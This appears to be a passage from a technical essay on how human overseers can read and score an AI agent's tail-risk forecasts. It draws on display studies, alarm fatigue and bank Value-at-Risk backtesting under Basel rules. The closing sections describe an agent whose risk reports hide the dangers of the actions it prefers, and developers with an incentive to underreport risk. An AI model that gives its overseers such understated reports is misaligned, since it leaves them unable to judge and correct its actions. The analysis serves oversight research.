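The bus and sports experiments dealt with ordinary variation. Buses came somewhat early or late, and a mistake wasted a few minutes. The displays that worked best there can omit a rare loss entirely, because the lowest of $N$ dots, like the lowest of a critic's $N$ quantiles, is at quantile level $1/(2N)$. The table gives how many dots would show a loss when the critic's distribution is exactly right.

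| Probability of the loss | 20 dots | 50 dots | 100 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 20 dots, the plot for action B is a single stack at 12. A loss with a probability of 0.1% needs at least 500 dots to appear. Kay and colleagues found no benefit from 100 dots over a smooth curve, but they point out that isolated dots in the tail stay easy to count even when the middle of the plot is too crowded. Large dotplots might therefore work for rare losses if the screen has room, but none of these studies tested that.

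A cumulative curve includes a rare loss but makes it hard to see. On a plot 200 pixels high, a loss with a 1% probability is a step of only 2 pixels. A density curve has the same problem. Magnifying the worst 5% of outcomes would make the step visible, but might make a rare loss look common.

People's estimates may also be too rough for small probabilities. The statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted implies that estimates vary less in absolute terms when the true probability is closer to zero. But extrapolated to a true probability of 1%, the model still gives a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for the 20-dot plot, twice the true probability. An overseer who must tell 1% from 0.1% needs a written number, preferably a count such as "1 run in 100".

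Some evidence supports using counts at this level. Padilla and colleagues describe a study that asked 1,000 gynaecologists for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. The disease affected 1% of women, and the test found 90% of cases but gave a false positive for 9% of healthy women. At first, 790 gynaecologists got the answer wrong. After training in turning the percentages into counts, 870 got it right. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 healthy women, so about 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer.

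### Reading about a rare loss and living with it

Even a person who reads the number correctly may give it the wrong weight. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles, describes three patterns, which Israelsen and colleagues summarise. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, they weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they overweight the probability of extreme outcomes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992 that a loss with probability $p$ gets the weight

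$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}}$$

At the estimated $\delta = 0.69$, people weight a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, and a 2% chance as if it were about 6%. An overseer who reads that B has a 2% chance of −88 might therefore treat that loss as three times as likely as it is.

People who learn the odds from experience tend to err the other way. In a 2004 experiment, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let some participants read the odds of a gamble and others learn them by drawing samples. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as if they were less likely. This is partly because small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who watches action B 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing the loss.

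An overseer reads a forecast and then watches what happens. A plausible guess is that a new overseer overreacts to the printed 2% but underreacts after months without a loss. None of the display experiments could detect such a change. In the bus study, every decision produced an arrival time that people could learn from, and they improved over the 40 decisions. If they had needed to learn from an event with a 1% chance of occurring on each decision, about 67% of them would have finished without seeing it.

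Simulator training could let overseers experience losses they would rarely see on duty. But making the losses frequent enough to be instructive also gives a false impression of how common they are, so the true count should stay on the screen.

### Warnings that usually come to nothing

Even when a perfect critic raises an alarm about action B, no loss follows 49 times out of 50. An imperfect critic also raises alarms in states that aren't dangerous. Suppose 1% of an agent's states carry B's 2% risk, the others are safe, and the alarm has the same error rates as the mammogram. Then only about 9% of alarms occur in a dangerous state, and about one alarm in 540 is followed by a loss.

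Repeated false alarms can teach people to stop responding. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Only one in 50 alarms about B precedes a loss, so an overseer who did the same would act on one in 50. Since nothing distinguishes that alarm from the other 49, this would prevent only about 2% of the losses.

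Ignoring such alarms can be a serious mistake. If stopping the agent does harm $C$ and the loss does harm $L$, stopping is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of the loss is above $C/L$. If the loss is 100 times as harmful as a stop, an overseer should stop the agent at any risk above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 stops will look unnecessary afterwards.

Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. Participants who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who received the recommendation that was best on average. Kay and colleagues explain that people may stop trusting a recommendation after it leads them to salt a road that doesn't freeze a few times, while a probability prepares them for that outcome.

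This is a reason to show the overseer "1 run in 50 ends at −88" beside the alarm, though it may not suit everyone. In the bus survey, a few people didn't want information about uncertainty because they feared becoming responsible for the decision. Overseers already have that responsibility, but designers should expect some to prefer a plain instruction, particularly when they have only seconds to act.

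Needless interventions can also do harm. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied 27 people who supervised an exploring robot. Novices' interventions had worse results than those of experienced participants, and in some scenarios worse results than leaving the robot alone. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and people with intermediate experience 4.2. The groups were very small, but the results suggest that a warning can increase risk if it prompts a confident novice to take over.

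A single overseer is unlikely to see enough alarms to judge whether they deserve attention. If each alarm correctly states a 2% risk of loss, the chance of seeing no losses falls below 5% only after 149 alarms. An organisation that pools forecasts and outcomes from many agents can reach that number much sooner, as long as it includes cases where the overseer let the agent continue, because nobody can observe whether a stopped agent would have caused the loss.

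## Observation: banks that report tail risk to supervisors

Bank supervisors have pooled risk forecasts and outcomes in this way for decades. Since a 1996 amendment to the international Basel rules, large banks have used their own models to report how much their trading could lose, and supervisors have checked the figures against actual results. As with a learned critic, people who can't inspect every detail act on a tail figure produced by a model, though the banks' models are not learned critics.

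### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, writes the rules, and national regulators put them into law. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank calculates a 99% VaR for its trading every day. This is the 1% VaR of earlier sections with the sign flipped, so losses should exceed it on one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

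Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A sound model should produce 2.5 on average. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now officially amber), and ten or more in the red zone. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against losses. The rules multiply the bank's own risk figure by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the yellow zone and by 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also ban the model.

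The table gives the chance of landing in each zone, based on the binomial probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. These probabilities assume that exceptions are independent.

| True rate of exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
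| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with twice the stated rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter threshold would catch more such banks but also flag more sound ones. A supervisor would need about 1,650 trading days, or six and a half years, to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate with less than a 5% chance of either error. The same test for a 0.1% tail would take about ten times as long.

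Individual trading desks face a looser test. A desk must stop using its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk that has exceptions at four times the stated rate at the 99% level would still pass that part of the test about 80% of the time.

Two details of the rules would also suit agents. A day with no risk figure counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by failing to report. The bank also compares its VaR with both its actual result and the result it would have had if nobody had traded that day, and the higher count of exceptions applies. The second comparison is necessary because VaR describes fixed positions. Similarly, when an overseer takes over from an agent, the outcome no longer tests the agent's forecast. With a simulator, a tester could restart the agent from the moment of the takeover and see what it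 would have done.

The results must also exclude fees and commissions, which the VaR doesn't cover. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks had included them in the data used to test their models. Suppose daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the correct VaR is 2.33. A bank that reports 1.86, which is 20% too low, will have exceptions on 3.1% of days. If its test data include a steady 0.5 a day in fees, the rate falls to 0.9% and the model looks sound.

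### Too cautious, then suddenly wrong

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, published the first direct evidence of how well these models worked. They obtained daily results and VaRs from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. The table gives the figures as returns, in standard deviations of each bank's daily results.

| Bank | Days | Average VaR | Actual 1% quantile | Exceptions | Exceptions in Aug–Oct 1998 |
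|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | −1.87 | −1.78 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 581 | −1.74 | −2.26 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 585 | −4.41 | −2.73 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 573 | −5.22 | −1.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 746 | −5.62 | −2.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 586 | −1.72 | −0.97 | 3 | 2 |

The banks had 16 exceptions when about 36 were due, so their reports were too cautious on average. But 14 of the 16 came in the three months after Russia defaulted on its debt. Bank 6 lost 16.4 standard deviations in one day, 15.4 more than its VaR, and this would count as one exception in the supervisors' tally, the same as a loss just over the VaR.

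Berkowitz and O'Brien also tested a much simpler forecast, a GARCH model, which raises its estimate of risk after large recent gains or losses. It used only each bank's past results, not its current holdings. Its VaRs were smaller than the banks' own in five cases out of six, yet its exception rate was about 1.2%, close to the target. When markets became turbulent in August 1998, its VaRs rose by 80–250% for four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. The comparison slightly favors GARCH, because its forecasts for the first 165 days used data from those same days. The test is still worth copying, because if a critic can't predict the tail better than a simple forecast from the agent's recent returns, its extra detail isn't helping the overseer.

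Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest and found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, where they expected 74. They blame deliberate caution and the practice of adding up the risks of different businesses without allowing for diversification. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggests that banks also overstate risk because supervisors penalise them for too many exceptions but not for too few.

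Besides requiring extra capital, this caution means supervisors get no early warning from the exception count. If a bank reports twice its true VaR, its risk can double before exceptions reach even the expected rate.

Perignon and Smith (2010), in *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*, found that banks published more about their VaRs between 1996 and 2005, but the figures became no more accurate. The most popular method, historical simulation, applies past market movements to the bank's current positions and takes the VaR from the resulting list of gains and losses. VaRs calculated this way contained very little information about future volatility.

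### The 2007–09 financial crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, most of them had almost no exceptions, and their average VaRs were about twice as large as they should have been. During the crisis, three banks had exceptions on 2.7–4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. At those two, the average VaR was less than a third of the actual cutoff for the worst 1% of daily losses.

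Over the whole period, the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run total would have passed them, although nearly all their exceptions came during the crisis. An overseer therefore needs to know both how many exceptions an agent had and when they happened.

The banks' models relied on one to five years of market history, which in 2007 was mostly calm, so their VaRs took months to catch up. A critic trained on a fixed store of old experience would have the same weakness if conditions changed. Still, at the three better-performing banks, a higher VaR tended to come before a day with a larger gain or loss, so the figures gave some indication of when risk was rising, even though they understated its size.

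O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) report in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* that the banks' VaRs were again too cautious after the crisis.

### Under-reporting by banks short of capital

A bank with a lower VaR needs less capital immediately, while any penalty for exceptions comes later. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe to test whether banks respond to this incentive. A sound model should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

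| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–06 | 0.09 |
| 2007–09 | 1.52 |
| 2010–13 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Banks had more exceptions after their capital fell. A drop of one standard deviation in a bank's capital ratio was associated with 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after adjusting for lasting differences between banks and conditions affecting all banks that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same drop in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

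A rival explanation is that some banks had poor models, which led them to lose money and then to keep having exceptions. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out using the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Because a yellow result brings extra scrutiny, a bank expecting to stay green has a stronger reason to be careful than one already heading for yellow. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those with three or fewer.

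That gap alone is weak evidence of deliberate under-reporting, since banks with more past exceptions probably have worse models, and only 24 observations were in the yellow group. Stronger evidence comes from the effect of low capital, which was larger in the yellow group, and this difference grew when Begley and colleagues compared only banks close to the boundary. When capital was low, reported VaRs also responded less to past market volatility, as they would if banks were choosing convenient assumptions. Deliberate under-reporting is plausible but unproven. Either way, supervisors received the least accurate reports from the banks least able to absorb a loss.

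### The move to expected shortfall

The loss at Bank 6 shows why regulators wanted a measure that reflects losses beyond the VaR. The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, as it stood in August 2026, makes capital depend on expected shortfall (CVaR), which banks calculate over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For a normal distribution, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33, but it exceeds that VaR by more when the tail is heavy. Countries adopt the standard on their own timetables.

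The zones, however, depend on exceptions to the 99% VaR. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it is an average over a few bad days, not a limit that each day's loss either exceeds or doesn't. It is also harder to estimate. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it by fitting an extreme-value curve to the banks' results. Their estimates were reasonably close to the actual average loss on exception days before the crisis, but understated it during the crisis.

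### Why CVaR can't be scored alone

A more basic objection concerns scoring. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins. For the contest to be fair, the true figure must have a lower expected penalty than any other. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a figure elicitable if such a rule exists. The mean is elicitable, because squared error rewards it. So is a quantile. If $v$ is the forecast of the quantile at level $\alpha$ and $z$ is the actual return, a suitable penalty is

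$$S(v,z) = \big(\mathbb{1}\{z < v\} - \alpha\big)(v - z)$$

This is the loss behind quantile regression, which QR-DQN uses in training.

Gneiting showed that CVaR isn't elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule always gives the true CVaR the lowest expected penalty. Action B, which returns 12 except for a 2% chance of −88, has a 5% CVaR of −28, and so does an action that always returns −28. If such a rule existed, a report of −28 would get the lowest expected penalty for both actions. If a coin flip chose between them, each report's expected penalty would be the average of its expected penalties for the two actions, so −28 would still have the lowest. But the worst 5% of outcomes would then consist of 1% at −88 and 4% at −28, making the true CVaR −40, so the rule would give the lowest expected penalty to the wrong report.

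Scoring forecasts with an unsuitable rule is worse than not scoring them. If an overseer judged CVaR forecasts for B by their squared distance from the returns, the true figure of −28 would have an average penalty of 1,640, while a forecast of 10, the mean return, would have 196, so the overseer would be rewarding forecasts of the mean. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that such rules can lead to "grossly misguided conclusions".

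### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

Critics of expected shortfall used this result to argue for keeping VaR. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, largely settled the dispute by proving that a rule can score the two figures as a pair, under mild conditions. The threshold formula for CVaR from earlier explains how. For a VaR forecast $v$ and an actual return $z$, let

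$$T = v - \frac{1}{\alpha}(v - z)^+$$

The average of $T$ is never above the true CVaR, and equals it when $v$ is the true VaR. If $e$ is the CVaR forecast and all such forecasts are above −100, one fair penalty is

$$S(v,e,z) = e^2 - 2(e + 100)\,T$$

Since $e + 100$ is positive, the expected penalty is lowest when the average of $T$ is as high as possible, which requires the true VaR. The average of $T$ is then the true CVaR, which is also the best choice of $e$. These are the average penalties for four forecasts of B at the 5% level.

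| Forecast VaR | Forecast CVaR | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −28 (both correct) | 4,816 |
| 12 | −40 | 4,960 |
| 0 | −28 | 5,853 |
| 12 | 12 (loss missed) | 6,416 |

The forecast in the third row has the correct CVaR but scores worse than one whose CVaR is off by 12, because its VaR is wrong. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that only joint estimates of VaR and CVaR can be compared. An overseer who wants to score an agent's CVaR forecast later must therefore record its VaR forecast too.

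A fair rule can still take a long time to identify the better critic. On every run without a loss, the critic that missed the danger gets a penalty 1,600 points lower than the correct critic's. On a run with a loss, the correct critic's penalty is lower by 158,400 points. Over 100 runs, the wrong critic wins if there are no losses, the two tie if there is one, and the correct critic wins if there are two or more, which has a probability of about 60%.

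Banks usually record one VaR per day, and Berkowitz and O'Brien noted that researchers could learn far more if banks recorded the whole forecast distribution. A distributional critic already produces a whole distribution, so an overseer could store all its quantiles and score each with the quantile penalty to see which parts of the distribution were wrong.

Scores rank critics but don't show whether the best one is good enough. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) also finds it unclear how to apply elicitability when each outcome comes from a different distribution, as in daily trading. Ranking two critics on the same runs still seems reasonable, because the true figures have the lowest expected penalty in each run. Counting exceptions to the VaR has an advantage for setting a pass mark, because if each forecast is right, the chance of an exception stays at the stated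 level even when the distribution changes from run to run.

### From banks to agents

Banks use VaR both to manage their trading and to report its risk, and an agent may likewise use its critic both to choose actions and to report their risk. Like the VaR-maximising agent discussed earlier, it will then favour actions whose danger does not appear in its own reports. Those reports would look like those of a bank that understates its risk, although nothing in the system intends to deceive.

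The critic is trained to reduce its prediction error, so training doesn't reward it for making tail risk look lower. Its developers, however, might benefit from a lower reported risk. They choose the training loss, the limits on extreme returns and the alarm level, and a company that has to stop its agent whenever the critic reports high tail risk has much the same incentive to underreport it as a bank short of capital. Having different people build and test the critic would reduce this problem.

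Banks also have better data for this kind of check. Each trading day gives a new result, and the results vary smoothly enough for exceptions to occur at about the stated rate. An agent's returns may instead cluster at a few values. For example, the correct 5% VaR for B is 12, but only 2% of runs fall below it, so simply counting exceptions would make a perfect critic look too cautious.

Simulators and large fleets can supply far more than 250 runs a year, but those runs may not be independent. Daily results at the six US banks were only weakly correlated, with correlations mostly below 0.2, yet their exceptions came in the same three months. Systems in a fleet that share a critic could likewise go wrong together when their surroundings change.

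Retraining makes the record harder to use, because old exceptions may come from a policy that no longer exists. If a developer updates the agent every 100 runs, a critic whose true exception rate is 2%, rather than the stated 1%, has a 13% chance of showing no exceptions before the next update. Pooling runs across versions gives a larger sample, but it tests the developer's general method of producing forecasts. To test the current critic, the overseer needs runs from that version.
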